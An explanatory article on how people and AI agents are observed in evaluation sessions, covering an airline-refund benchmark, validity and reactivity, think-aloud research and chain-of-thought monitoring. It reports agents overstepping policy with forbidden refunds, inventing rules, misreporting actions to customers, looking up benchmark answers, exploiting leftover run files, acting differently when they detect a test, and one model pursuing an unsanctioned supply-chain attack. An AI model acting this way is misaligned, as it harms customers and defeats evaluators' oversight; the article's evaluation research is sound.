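# How people and AI agents are observed in controlled evaluation sessions

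## What a controlled evaluation session is

A controlled evaluation session is a test in which an evaluator sets a task, arranges the surroundings in advance and records what the participant does. The participant may be a person, an AI agent, or a person and an agent working together. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools and reacting to the results. Product designers run these sessions to find out where people go wrong with a website or a device, such as a new ticket machine. AI developers and outside evaluators run them to find out what an agent can do and how it behaves while doing the task.

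The practice comes from laboratory psychology. In Leipzig in 1879, Wilhelm Wundt began systematically giving people set tasks under fixed conditions and recording their responses. During the Second World War, researchers studied how people used aircraft controls. As personal computers spread from the early 1980s, usability testing became a standard step in software design. Evaluators watched people try to use a product for its intended purpose instead of asking what they thought of it. Agent evaluation followed in the 2020s. *Emergence of Agentic AI* (2026), a review of the field, lists several early test sets, including AgentBench, with eight interactive environments; WebArena, with multi-step tasks on websites such as online shops; SWE-bench, with software issues to fix, of which Claude 2 solved 1.96%; and GAIA, with 466 real-world questions.

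### The parts of a session

Suppose an AI agent runs an airline's customer-service chat. A traveller with a cheap ticket asks for a refund, which the company's written policy forbids on that fare, but the agent has the tools to pay it anyway. An evaluator can stage this request to see what the agent does. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a test of this kind that many later studies reuse. Its mock airline has 300 flights and 2,000 reservations.

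The *participant* here is the agent. The *task* is the traveller's request together with the policy that governs it. Yao and colleagues fixed the right answer beforehand by rewording the traveller's instructions over repeated trials until only one final state of the database could be correct. The *surroundings* are that database, thirteen tools for reading or changing it, and a simulated user, which is a second language model that plays the traveller from a script the agent never sees.

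The *facilitator* runs the session. In a usability laboratory, this is a person who reads out the instructions and decides when to help. In an agent test, it is usually a program. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls this program the evaluation harness. The *observer* watches live or studies the session afterwards, and for agents may be a person or an LLM judge (a language model that reads logs and labels the behaviour in them). The *record* is the material left after the session. For an agent, this is mainly the transcript, which shows the agent's instructions, messages, tool calls and tool results in order.

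The last part is the *measure*, the rule that turns a record into a result. In τ-bench, it is the product of two checks, r = r_action × r_output, each worth 0 or 1. The first is 1 only if the final database is identical to the correct one, and the second is 1 only if the agent's messages contain every required piece of information, such as a price. A task involving a forbidden refund often requires no particular information in the messages. The result then depends only on the database, so the run passes if nothing in it changes and fails if the agent issues the refund.

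### What the agent consists of

Researchers have no standard definition of "agent". Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, sort the existing accounts by five dimensions: interaction with an environment, learning and adaptation, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour, and coherence over time. The airline's agent is a fairly clear case. It consists of a language model, which by itself only produces text, and a scaffold of prompts, tools and a control loop, which makes the model an agent.

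A run is one attempt at one task, and it goes roughly as follows. The scaffold passes the model the policy, a list of tools and the traveller's first message. The model writes a request to look up the reservation. The scaffold executes it and returns the fare class and purchase date. The model then writes its next step, and the loop repeats until the conversation ends. Before a reply or a tool call, the model may also write out reasoning, called its chain of thought. For example, it might write that the ticket is a basic fare and the traveller bought it last week, so the policy rules out a refund. An evaluator has to establish separately whether the model refused for that reason, even though the reasoning looks like an explanation of the refusal that follows.

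A result depends on both the model and the scaffold. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research, and 95% after staff fixed over-strict grading and vague task descriptions and switched to a less constraining scaffold. Because these changes were made together, the two scores do not show how much of the gain came from the scaffold.

### One verdict, many kinds of conduct

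If the evaluator looks only at the database, very different runs of the refund task come out alike.

| What the agent does | Final database | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Looks up the ticket, refuses and explains the rule | Unchanged | Pass |
| Ends the chat without looking anything up | Unchanged | Pass |
| Refuses, citing a rule that the policy does not contain | Unchanged | Pass |
| Promises the refund but never issues it | Unchanged | Pass |
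| Disregards the policy and pays | Refund recorded | Fail |
| Misreads the fare as refundable and pays | Refund recorded | Fail |
| Finds a permitted route to a refund that the evaluator overlooked | Refund recorded | Fail |

Cases like these occur in real benchmarks. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that an agent that does nothing passes 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks, and gives a cancellation and refund request as an example. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) says the database check captures whether the agent understood the task, but the check can't do this when the right answer is to leave the database unchanged. Anthropic describes a case like the one in the last row, a flight-booking task that Opus 4.5 "failed" by finding a policy loophole that served the customer better than the expected answer.

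Yao and colleagues had warned that a full score might be necessary but not sufficient for success, since an agent could process a return without the confirmation that the policy requires. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) tried to count such cases in *Beyond Task Completion*. They ran three models on τ-bench and checked each reported success for violations, such as breaking the policy, describing it incorrectly, or telling the customer that the agent had done something it hadn't. Depending on the model and the domain, 27% to 78% of the successes included at least one violation.

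The upper figure may be too high, because an LLM judge made these calls. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) found that such judges err in both directions, using a test very close to the refund case. A customer asks the agent to cancel a reservation that the policy does not allow it to cancel. The agent cancels it, and the conversation ends politely. The database check fails the run, but the LLM judge, which reads the transcript, passes it. Without added safeguards, agents made forbidden changes in 19.3% of Im's airline runs. Two people labelled a sample of 120 runs by hand and found a forbidden change in 11. The standard judge passed all 11, even when given the policy. The strongest judge passed six without the policy. With the policy, it caught all 11 but also failed most of the correct runs.

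Eleven cases are few, one of the two labellers was the author, and the agents ran on models from April 2025. Still, the result suggests that reading the transcript can't replace checking the outcome. A reader can catch the invented rule, which a database check misses, but may overlook the forbidden refund, which the check catches, because the conversation was courteous.

Agent evaluators increasingly examine whole runs. Chen, Rabanser and colleagues make the case for this in *Emerging Trends in AI Agent Evaluation* (October 2026), an overview led from Princeton with co-authors from Stanford, the UK AI Security Institute and the Brookings Institution. They argue that an agent can use its tools and environment to take shortcuts that don't show in its final answer. Evaluators also struggle to tell which component caused a change in an agent's score. Brookings' *How can we best evaluate agentic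 AI* likewise describes many existing practices as built for static models and ill-suited to systems that act over time.

Examining whole runs is expensive, though. Chen and colleagues mention agents that cost tens of thousands of dollars in credits to evaluate on a single benchmark. They also describe transcripts so numerous that evaluators need software to read them, and that software must itself be evaluated. Anthropic advises against scoring an agent on a prescribed sequence of steps, because agents regularly find valid routes that the designer did not foresee. An evaluator who required the airline's agent to look up the ticket first would fail an agent that asked the traveller for the fare class before opening the reservation. Evaluators can still read the whole run under this advice, as long as they read to understand the result and don't treat every departure from the expected path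 as an error.

### Where the definition stops

*How to build and maintain an agentic evaluation* (Ghosh, 2026) describes an AI evaluation as something that sets tasks, checks answers or actions, and produces a score. This benchmark score is usually an average over many runs. Each run is a session, and someone who has only the average cannot distinguish between the first four rows of the table.

Monitoring a product in use also differs from a controlled session because nobody sets the tasks. The airline can log every real refund request, and the logs will include situations no evaluator thought to stage, but nobody has decided in advance which requests the agent should refuse. Anthropic lists this lack of a known right answer among the weaknesses of monitoring, along with the fact that problems reach customers first. A field study is a planned observation of work the researcher didn't set,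 such as a week spent watching the airline's service staff handle whatever requests come in.

A test with live internet access is harder to classify as controlled. If the airline's agent can browse the open web, the evaluator still sets the task and keeps the record, but no longer controls the whole environment. A page may change between runs or contain the answers. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Narayanan, 2025) reports from 21,730 runs that some agents searched for the benchmark on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets and models, instead of solving the task. An agent with open access can also affect people who have no part in the test. In October 2026, AISI, the UK AI Security Institute, published an update on security changes to its own evaluations, and later that month it published an examination of why the model Mythos 5 had pursued an unsanctioned attack on a software supply chain.

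An agent's run can reasonably be considered a controlled session to the extent that the evaluator decides beforehand what the agent may access and stores what it receives, so that someone else can reconstruct what the agent was reacting to. If access is unrestricted and no pages are stored, the run is closer to a field study, and comparisons between agents tested on different days are weak. A sandbox, an isolated computing environment, restores control but makes the session somewhat less realistic.

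### Three forms of session

In the oldest type of controlled evaluation session, an evaluator observes a person using a system. For example, a traveller tries to claim a refund through an online form on an airline's website. The evaluator can time her and see her clicks, hesitations and errors, but has to infer what she believed at each moment. She might pause for a long time over the "submit" button because she is unsure about the rules, is reading carefully, or has heard a noise in the corridor.

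When an agent works alone, the observable record is far more complete in one respect, because the scaffold can store every message and tool call. This also applies to sessions with a simulated traveller, since no person takes part. The evaluator must still infer why the agent refused and whether it would refuse again. Model outputs vary from run to run, so a single refusal is weak evidence of what the agent would do next time. The chain of thought may help explain the refusal, but Chen and colleagues point out that outside evaluators often get less of it than they would like, because the leading developers now release summaries instead of the raw text.

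In a joint session, a person and an AI system work on the task together and the evaluator observes both. A human clerk at the airline might handle the refund request with an agent that drafts replies and looks up fares. The evaluator can see who proposes what and which proposals the clerk changes. The evaluator usually has to infer whether the clerk accepted a draft because she agreed with it or because she never read it, and how much she and the agent each contributed to the result.

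Tests of an agent alone are a poor guide to how much it helps the person using it. Chen and colleagues cite a randomized trial by METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, in which software developers took longer to complete their tasks when they used AI tools, contrary to expectations. The trial used tools from early 2025, and the size of the effect has probably changed since then, but what a tool can do can still differ from what it does for its user.

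### Validity and reactivity

A session has internal validity to the extent that its result has the cause the evaluator thinks it has. If the airline's agent refuses the refund, the evaluator may conclude that it follows policy, but the refund tool may have returned an error, or the agent may refuse everybody. A second task, in which the traveller is entitled to the refund, distinguishes an agent that follows policy from one that always refuses. Anthropic recommends testing both where a behaviour should occur and where it shouldn't. Each run also needs a clean start. In some internal tests, Anthropic saw Claude gain an unfair advantage by examining the file history left by earlier runs.

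External validity is the extent to which the result holds outside the session. The simulated traveller follows a script that permits one correct outcome. Real travellers change their story, produce a doctor's letter, or threaten to call a lawyer, and an agent that held firm against the script may give in to them. The two kinds of validity conflict here because the script makes the result easy to interpret but makes the traveller less like a real customer.

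Reactivity is a change in behaviour or performance caused by the method of observation. A traveller who knows that a researcher is watching may read fare conditions she would normally skip. An agent might notice signs of a test, such as placeholder names in the database, and follow the policy more strictly than it would with a paying customer. The method can affect behaviour even when the participant doesn't mind being watched. If an evaluator asks the traveller to say her thoughts aloud as she fills in the form, the evaluator learns more about why she pauses for a long time over the button, but the request may also change what she does next.

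## Thinking aloud: what people can report and what reporting changes

In a think-aloud session, the participant says what she is thinking as she works on a task. Psychologists used the method long before usability evaluators took it up in the early 1980s. Hertzum and Holmegaard (2013), in *Thinking Aloud in the Presence of Interruptions and Time Constraints*, cite repeated surveys in which practitioners named the method among their most important tools. In concurrent thinking aloud, the participant talks while she does the task, such as filling in an airline's refund form. In retrospective thinking aloud, she fills in the form silently and talks afterwards, usually while watching a recording of her screen.

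Anyone who relies on such reports assumes that the traveller can say what she was thinking and that saying it doesn't alter what she does. Psychologists have argued about both assumptions for decades.

### Why people can be wrong about their own reasons

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people may have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their choices and judgements. When asked why they did something, people answer, usually without hesitation, but on this account they work the answer out from a general theory of what causes such behaviour, much as an onlooker would.

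In one of their studies, 52 passers-by in a shop looked at four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a row and said which was the best quality. They preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the interviewer asked directly whether it might have mattered, nearly everyone denied it.

In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words and then did a word-association task. Those who had learned the pair "ocean-moon" were more likely to answer "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. Across eight such tests, memorising the pairs raised the frequency of the expected answers from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall the pairs, but they almost never gave them as a reason for their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it. When the researchers suggested that the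 pairs had played a part, about a third agreed that they probably had. These reports matched the real effect badly, because for some words nobody reported an influence, and for others far more students reported one than the pairs could have influenced.

Nisbett and Wilson also drew on an experiment that Maier published in 1931. Two cords hung from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other, and participants had to tie the ends together. The hardest solution was to attach a weight to one cord and swing it like a pendulum. When people were stuck, Maier wandered about the room and casually set a cord in motion, and they typically found the solution within 45 seconds. Many then said the idea had just dawned on them. A psychology professor described picturing monkeys swinging from trees. Under persistent questioning, slightly less than a third mentioned the swinging cord,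 and even they may have been guessing. Some participants had first seen a useless hint, a weight twirling on a cord, and all of them credited that hint and denied that the swinging cord had played any part.

People still tend to explain their behaviour correctly when the real cause is noticeable and is something they would expect to have that effect. If the traveller gives up on the refund form after a red error message and blames the message, she is probably right, and anyone who watched her would probably be right too. If the form instead offers cash on the left and a voucher on the right, and she picks the voucher, she will probably explain her choice by something she likes about vouchers. To find out whether position mattered, an evaluator has to swap the two options for half the travellers and compare the two groups' choices.

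The evidence has limits. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge that they picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions about what would influence people were no more accurate than the participants' reports. Critics objected that they had never defined the processes that people supposedly cannot report. For an evaluator, the most important limit is timing, because the shoppers and students answered questions about causes after they had responded, and none of them talked while deciding.

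### The reply from memory research

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, accepted that people give inaccurate reports but attributed the inaccuracy to the questions people were asked. They treated a verbal report as a measurement, like a reaction time or a record of eye movements. They argued that a psychologist who records speech needs a theory of how people produce it, just as a physicist who weighs an object needs at least a rough theory of the balance.

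Their theory starts from two kinds of memory. Short-term memory holds the few items, perhaps four, that a person has just attended to. Long-term memory holds far more, but retrieval from it is slow and sometimes brings up the wrong thing. People can report the contents of short-term memory directly, and they can often recover some of what was there a little earlier. They cannot report something they never attended to, so if asked about it, they have to infer an answer.

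Mental arithmetic shows which steps people can report. Someone multiplying 17 by 45 has to keep intermediate results such as 315 in mind and can report them, while someone adding 3 and 4 recalls the answer directly from long-term memory, with no steps to report. Recognising a familiar object takes perhaps a tenth of a second and also leaves no reportable stages. With practice, more steps become automatic, so people do them faster and can no longer report them. A traveller who has claimed a dozen refunds may therefore have nothing to report while she types her booking number. The theory concerns human memory, so it doesn't by itself cover a language model's chain of thought.

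On this account, the stocking shoppers failed because position influenced them without catching their attention, and being asked "why?" forced them to guess. Hurlburt (1990), in *Sampling Normal and Schizophrenic Inner Experience*, took the dispute between the two pairs of authors as typical of the polarised positions on introspection. But both sides expect the same failure from the shoppers. Ericsson and Simon defend a different kind of report, the running sequence of a person's thoughts, which the experiments with stockings and detergents don't test.

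Even a report that faithfully records a person's thoughts can leave out a cause of their choice. If a shopper had thought aloud, she might have said "this one feels smoother" without mentioning the item's position, which influenced her choice.

The wording of a question also affects how strong the answer is as evidence. Ericsson and Simon compare several ways of finding out whether a person pursued a particular subgoal, and their comparison also applies to the refund form. If the evaluator asks "Did you check the fare conditions?", the traveller can say yes without remembering anything. If the evaluator asks whether she checked anything and what it was, she has to supply the content herself, though she can tell from the question what kind of answer is wanted. The best evidence is an unprompted remark during the task, such as "basic fare... what does it say about basic fare", because it would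 be hard to produce without having had the thought.

### Three levels of verbalization

Ericsson and Simon sort what people say by how much mental work comes between the thought and the words. The utterances below are invented examples about the refund form.

| Level | What the traveller does | What she might say | Predicted effect on the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Speaks words that are already in her mind | "Booked Tuesday... twenty-four hours... so Wednesday" | None |
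| 2 | Puts an image or other wordless thought into words | "The little plane, top left... the grey one" | May slow her down |
| 3 | Selects, explains or works out something she would not otherwise have attended to | "I'm choosing 'other' because none of these reasons fits a family emergency" | May change what she thinks and does |

Level 3 includes more than explanations. If the evaluator asks the traveller to report only the labels that confuse her, she has to check each thought against that instruction before she speaks. Ericsson and Simon give the example of drivers who must call out every traffic hazard they see. Describing her hand movements as she makes them is also Level 3 if she would normally move the mouse without paying attention to her hand.

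An utterance's level is not always clear. "They really don't want me to find this" may be a sentence that ran through the traveller's head (Level 1) or a comment she composed for the evaluator (Level 3). The style of speech gives some indication of which it is. Ericsson and Simon (1998), in *How to Study Thinking in Everyday Life*, describe genuine think-aloud speech as fragments that the speaker rarely corrects. People who are explaining something to a listener monitor and correct their words so that the listener can follow.

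Classic thinking aloud asks only for Levels 1 and 2. Relaxed thinking aloud also allows Level 3, so the traveller may explain, complain and suggest improvements.

### How the classic procedure runs

The evaluator tells the participant to concentrate on the task and say her thoughts aloud, without describing or explaining them. She then practises, a warm-up that Ericsson and Simon recommend because people, especially students, expect to have to explain themselves when somebody is listening.

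One of Ericsson and Simon's warm-up tasks is to multiply 24 by 36 in one's head. A typical participant says "carry the 2", then "fourteen", then "one forty four", and later "seven twenty". She has multiplied 4 by 6 to get 24 and carried the 2, then multiplied 2 by 6 and added the 2 to get 14, which gives her 144. The 720 is 24 times 30. She never describes her method, but an analyst can recover it by listing in advance the ways a person could do the calculation and checking which would produce these numbers in this order. They call for such a task analysis before anyone interprets a recording. For the refund form, it would list the ways a traveller could find out whether her fare is refundable.

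Hertzum and Holmegaard gave participants four practice tasks: multiplying 11 by 12, counting the windows in a friend's home, naming 20 animals, and taking a pen apart and putting it back together. People already think through the multiplication mostly in words. Counting the windows requires them to put a mental picture into words, and the pen task requires them to talk while their hands are busy, which is closer to using a website.

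If the participant falls silent during the session, the evaluator says only "keep talking". If the traveller pauses at the "submit" button, for example, this prompt gives her no hint, whereas "What's confusing you about the button?" would suggest that the button is confusing and ask her for a diagnosis. Ericsson and Simon warn that people may infer from a request for particular information which parts of the task are important, and may change how they work to have the answer ready next time.

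### Do the reports match what people did?

The claim that thinking aloud shows thought without changing it is true only if the thoughts that matter reach the person's attention, she reports them correctly, and she thinks as she would have in silence.

Much of a person's thinking never reaches their attention, and some of what does goes unsaid. If the traveller never mentions the fare conditions, the evaluator can't conclude that she never thought about them. In Dansereau's study of mental multiplication, two of the faster participants came to say only the problem and the intermediate results as they practised, and they felt that reporting everything interfered with retrieving information. Ericsson and Simon concede that think-aloud recordings often give a rather incomplete account of the knowledge and processes behind a performance, but they point out that even experts, who might be expected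 to do everything automatically, voice a good deal of planning and evaluation. The theory also expressly excludes feelings from the thoughts it considers, as Hertzum and Holmegaard note, although a designer may badly want to know when the traveller became annoyed.

Researchers can check some of what people say against their eye movements. Hertzum (2024), in *Concurrent or Retrospective Thinking Aloud in Usability Tests*, describes a study in which Guan and colleagues tracked people's eyes during a task and compared the tracks with their later reports. The parts of the screen people mentioned overlapped by 88% with the parts they had looked at. Another 9% of the reports were misstatements, which included elements between those the person had looked at. The remaining 3% were fabrications, which mentioned elements that didn't appear in the eye record.

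This result is encouraging, but it shows only that people giving retrospective reports can remember fairly well where they looked. It cannot show what they were thinking at the time. The traveller may look at the fare conditions while wondering how to get home. The 3% also doesn't measure how often people invent reasons, as the stocking shoppers did.

In another study that Hertzum cites, McDonald and colleagues compared retrospective reports with concurrent ones and found only 2.4% inaccuracies. Earlier laboratory work, however, found substantial forgetting or fabrication in retrospective reports on every task it used, and concluded that researchers should check such reports empirically instead of relying on a theory to guarantee them. Because these results differ so much, such checks also make sense for the refund form. If the traveller says she read the conditions before pressing the button,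 the evaluator can check the recording to see whether she ever opened them.

### Does talking change the task?

When Ericsson and Simon published their theory in 1980, only a few experiments had compared talking and silent participants under identical conditions. In one, by Karpf, 40 people thought aloud and 20 worked silently while learning which feature, such as size or colour, distinguished the correct letter in a pair. The groups solved about the same number of problems, but those who thought aloud took about 50% longer. That fits the prediction for Level 2, since the letters were pictures that people could easily put into words.

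Newell and Simon had made a looser comparison between seven people who thought aloud while working out logic proofs and 64 who had worked silently for other investigators. Both groups tried essentially the same steps about equally often. Comparing steps is more informative than counting correct answers, because two people can reach the same answer through different steps.

Asking people for reasons clearly improved their performance. Gagné and Smith used the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, and required some participants to give a reason for every move. These participants needed fewer moves and did better on a harder version afterwards. Wilder and Harvey repeated the experiment and told one group to state the reasons only to themselves. That group improved just as much. People evidently did better because they had to think of a reason,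 whether or not they said it aloud.

Fox, Ericsson and Best tested the theory on a much larger scale in *Do Procedures for Verbal Reporting of Thinking Have to Be Reactive?* (2011). They pooled 94 studies, with almost 3,500 participants, that compared people who reported their thoughts with people who did the same task in silence. The pooled correlation between thinking aloud and performance was r = −.03. People who thought aloud did very slightly worse, but the difference was statistically indistinguishable from zero, even after the researchers allowed for whether the task was mainly visual. But describing or explaining one's thoughts raised performance. All the procedures tended to make the task take longer.

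According to Hertzum and Holmegaard, the result for thinking aloud is based on 47 studies with 1,995 participants, and the result for explaining on 27 studies with 875 participants. The thinking-aloud studies are strong evidence that classic thinking aloud has little average effect on accuracy, but weaker evidence about any particular task, because a gain in one study can cancel a loss in another. One of the meta-analysis's three authors also co-wrote the theory it tested, so results from other groups carry some extra weight.

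Several of those results fit the theory less well. Gilhooly and colleagues gave people verbal and spatial problems. Those who thought aloud solved fewer of the spatial problems than the control group, but did no worse on the verbal ones. The theory allows for Level 2 speech slowing people down, but it doesn't predict that they will fail at problems they would otherwise have solved. Hertzum cites further studies in which classic thinking aloud changed how people braked and accelerated while driving, and how they perceived time.

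Other studies examined faces and insight problems, which are puzzles whose solution comes suddenly and by steps the solver can't report. Schooler and Engstler-Schooler found that people who had described a face were worse at recognising it later. They suggested that putting something into words draws attention to whatever is easy to say and away from the rest. Ericsson and Simon replied, convincingly for the face experiments, that the researchers had not followed the think-aloud procedure. Participants had to describe each feature of the face in as much detail as possible for five minutes, which makes the task Level 3 because it demands particular content.

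Ali and Peebles (2013), in *Reactivity effects of concurrent verbalisation during a graph comprehension task*, tried to answer the objection. They gave 60 psychology students six line graphs each and told those who talked while working to think aloud without justifying what they said. Students who studied the graphs silently and then explained them interpreted more graphs correctly than students who thought aloud. The study included two more groups that talked while they worked, one with nobody else in the room and one that gave a summary at the end, to rule out the experimenter's presence or the summary as the cause.

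Ali and Peebles go too far in saying that their results "definitively demonstrate" that talking affects performance. Each group had only 15 students, and the follow-up tests found a reliable difference only between the silent group and the ordinary think-aloud group. If talking itself did the harm, the other two groups that talked should also have done reliably worse than the silent one. The experiment still gives a reason to doubt that the problem is confined to faces and sudden insights.

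Most laboratory tasks also leave out the interruptions that come with real work. Hertzum and Holmegaard had 32 people crack four-digit codes in a game like Mastermind, half of them thinking aloud, while a second small task interrupted them every 15 to 25 seconds. Thinking aloud affected how many codes people solved, how long they took and how they moved their eyes, but the effect depended on whether a sound, a flash on the screen, both or nothing announced the interruption. Those who thought aloud also spent longer responding to interruptions. A limit of 25 seconds per guess made no comparable difference.

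Giving reasons doesn't always help, either. In Dickson and colleagues' simulated forest fire, people who stated reasons for their actions performed worse than people who said nothing. The think-aloud group fell in between and did not differ reliably from either. Unlike a puzzle, the fire kept changing while people thought of a reason for their next move.

Most of the work on the refund form is reading and choosing between phrases, so classic thinking aloud probably won't change whether the traveller succeeds. Picking a new seat from a cabin plan is closer to the spatial problems, so it would be wise to have some travellers do that task silently for comparison. The airline should not publish think-aloud times as estimates of how long either task takes.

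### Talking during the task or after it

Retrospective thinking aloud seems to avoid the problem, since the traveller finishes the form before she starts to talk. Hertzum pooled 42 comparisons of concurrent and retrospective thinking aloud from 29 studies.

| Outcome | Comparisons | Pooled effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task success | 16 | 0.04 | −0.06 to 0.14 |
| Task time | 9 | −0.43 | −0.64 to −0.21 |
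| Number of usability problems found | 14 | −0.07 | −0.52 to 0.37 |
| Total time, including the talking | 6 | 2.09 | −0.48 to 4.67 |
| Share of remarks that explain something or state a problem | 4 | 1.27 | −1.31 to 3.85 |

A positive number means the outcome was higher in retrospective sessions than in concurrent ones. If the interval includes zero, the data don't show which was higher.

The effect on task success is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the retrospective success rate to the concurrent one, so an effect of 0.04 means a ratio of about 1.04. If 70 of 100 travellers completed the form while talking, about 73 would complete it in silence, with an interval of roughly 66 to 81. The other effects are Hedges' g, which is the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much people differ. An effect of −0.43 on task time means that people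 who talked during the task took a little under half a standard deviation longer. In one experiment by van den Haak and colleagues, where the effect was somewhat larger than average, people who talked took 26.1 minutes and those who worked in silence took 21.5.

Hertzum concludes that the choice of method does not affect the number of problems found, treating a non-significant effect of 0.15 or less as no effect. But the interval is wide for such a conclusion, and the individual studies disagree sharply. On a university website, Alshammari and colleagues found 16.8 problems per person with concurrent thinking aloud and 9.0 with retrospective. Another comparison, by van den Haak and colleagues, found 13.1 with concurrent and 16.0 with retrospective. Neither method is consistently better, but one may find many more problems than the other for a given product.

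The review's abstract says that retrospective participants give more explanations, but the pooled figure comes from only four studies with 90 participants, and its interval includes zero. In two of the studies, explanations and statements of problems made up a much larger share of what people said afterwards than of what they said during the task (44% against 14% in one, 50% against 29% in the other). In the remaining two, the shares were almost the same. A fifth study, which didn't publish enough figures to be pooled, also found more explanations afterwards.

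In the discussion, Hertzum calls the difference only "probable" and argues that a large effect can miss statistical significance when few studies exist. That is a good reason to keep investigating the difference, but it doesn't justify the flat statement in the abstract. An evaluator who needs explanations can't count on getting more of them by waiting until the end, and any additional remarks don't seem to reveal more usability problems.

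Having people wait to report until after a task can still affect how they do it. Ericsson and Simon noted that people who know they will have to report may behave differently from the start. Willis and McDonald found that people who reported after each task worked more slowly and made more errors than people who reported once at the end of the session. One of their participants said that at the back of her mind she "needed to remember what I was doing".

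A recording helps people remember. In a test of a simple game, Charoenpruksachat and Longani found an average of 6.0 problems per person when players watched a replay and 4.3 when they did not. Replays take time, though, and some people dislike them. In a study by Peute and colleagues, sessions lasted about 87 minutes with retrospective reports and 50 with concurrent ones. Franz and colleagues tested an email program with frail, elderly people and had to stop three of five retrospective sessions because the participants found it stressful to watch their own mistakes. All four concurrent sessions finished, but the participants stopped thinking aloud as soon as they got stuck, when the evaluators most needed to hear from them. For a chatbot, the chat history can serve as a quicker reminder than a video. In an experiment by Ji and Rau that used it, retrospective and concurrent reporting took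 about the same total time.

### Why evaluators ask "why" anyway

According to surveys that Hertzum cites, usability practitioners use concurrent thinking aloud much more than retrospective. One practical objection to the retrospective kind is that it takes too long. Practitioners also tend to use the relaxed form, in which the evaluator asks questions during the session. In Hertzum's examples, the evaluator asks the participant why she pressed the enter key, whether she saw a certain column, and how easy something was to find.

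All of these depart from "keep talking" in different ways. The question about the enter key prompts the kind of answer that the stocking shoppers gave. The participant learns from the question about the column that the column exists and that somebody thinks it matters, so the evaluator can no longer find out whether she would have discovered it herself. Asking whether something was easy to find makes her stop and assess the product when she would otherwise have moved on.

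According to Hertzum and Holmegaard, usability evaluators tend to regard changes in behaviour as less important than the value of the additional information. A recording that contains only "refund... basic... no... back" may not give a designer enough information to decide what to change. Evaluators also want to know how the product makes people feel, which the classic procedure leaves out. If the traveller explains that she thought "non-refundable" applied to the seat and not the fare, the designer has learned something useful, even if the question slowed the traveller down.

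Participants also make the classic procedure hard to follow. They know the product is being tested, and they may offer opinions because they assume evaluators want them. All the studies in Hertzum's pooled figure described their method as classic, which should exclude explanations, yet explanations and statements of problems made up between 14% and 50% of what people said. Hertzum suggests that evaluators may need to get better at instructing participants.

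The pooled result on task success partly supports the practitioners. Across relaxed and classic sessions, success rates did not differ reliably between people who talked during the task and people who worked in silence. However, the relaxed studies tended to show larger differences. In one, by Eger and colleagues, people completed 42% of tasks when they talked as they worked, and 100% when they worked silently and then talked over a replay of the screen. That study was small and was the only one of the 16 comparisons with a significant difference, so it suggests that talking in relaxed sessions may lower success but does not reliably show by how much.

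How much an evaluator should probe depends on the purpose of the session. Questions during the task do limited harm if the airline wants a list of confusing labels, but every question counts as help if it wants to know how many travellers can claim a refund unaided. Researchers who study how process-control operators cope with alarms and time pressure have long kept to the classic procedure, because they need to see what operators do when nobody is questioning them.

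The airline's evaluator can get much of both by saying only "keep talking" until the traveller has finished all her tasks, then asking about the long pause while they watch the recording together. The traveller's answer is still a hypothesis about why she paused. If she says the button's wording put her off, the evaluator can change it and see whether the next travellers pause there too.

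## Whether a model's chain of thought is a think-aloud report

A model's chain of thought looks much like what a person says when thinking aloud, and some researchers treat it as a think-aloud report. *THiNK* (2025) has language models rewrite flawed maths problems and describes the models as participants in a think-aloud protocol. *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models* (2025) uses a theory of how people solve problems to label the sentences in models' reasoning. *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (2025) recorded 18 people thinking aloud and used the recordings to develop instructions for labelling models' reasoning.

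Labels of this kind describe the text. An evaluator who wants to know how the model reached its answer needs a further argument, which by analogy with people would go like this:

1. The model writes the text while it does the task.
2. The text contains the information the model is using.
3. Writing the text does not alter the task.
4. The text is therefore evidence of the process that produced the answer.

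### Text written during the task

The first premise is true of reasoning that comes before the answer. A language model writes in tokens, each a word or part of a word, and every token becomes part of the input for the next. But many models produce both a reasoning text and a reply to the user, so an evaluator who sees only the reply, or a summary of the reasoning, is reading text written after the reasoning.

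The second premise is harder to defend, because a model can take a step without writing it down. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) describes an experiment in which Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. A feature associated with Texas became active inside the model before it answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced that feature with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The model had evidently used Texas as an intermediate step, but nobody could have learned this from its answer.

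People skip steps too. A traveller who knows the geography would say "Austin" without mentioning Texas. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) makes a similar comparison with the brain, which runs many processes in parallel while the person experiences a single sequence of thoughts. Gaps in the text are therefore no reason to reject the analogy. A stronger reason to reject it would be if the text contained steps that had no bearing on the answer, such as a textbook derivation for an answer the model would have given anyway.

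### Writing that changes the answer

The third premise is false for many tasks. Classic thinking aloud leaves people's accuracy about the same on average, but writing out reasoning often improves a model's answers, which is why developers adopted the technique. A person doing mental arithmetic must remember intermediate results whether or not she says them aloud, while a model that writes one down can read it back later. This makes chain of thought more like working on paper than like thinking aloud.

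An evaluator who turns on a model's reasoning is testing a different system from the one that runs without it. If an airline tests its agent with reasoning on and then deploys it with reasoning off to save money, the test results may not apply to the deployed agent.

However, the argument's conclusion may still hold without this premise. If the model needs the written text to get the answer, the text must contain something that the answer depends on. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, credits Baker and colleagues with a related argument that reasoning text can help someone monitor a model without exactly matching its internal computation, as long as the text tends to reveal the behaviour the monitor is looking for.

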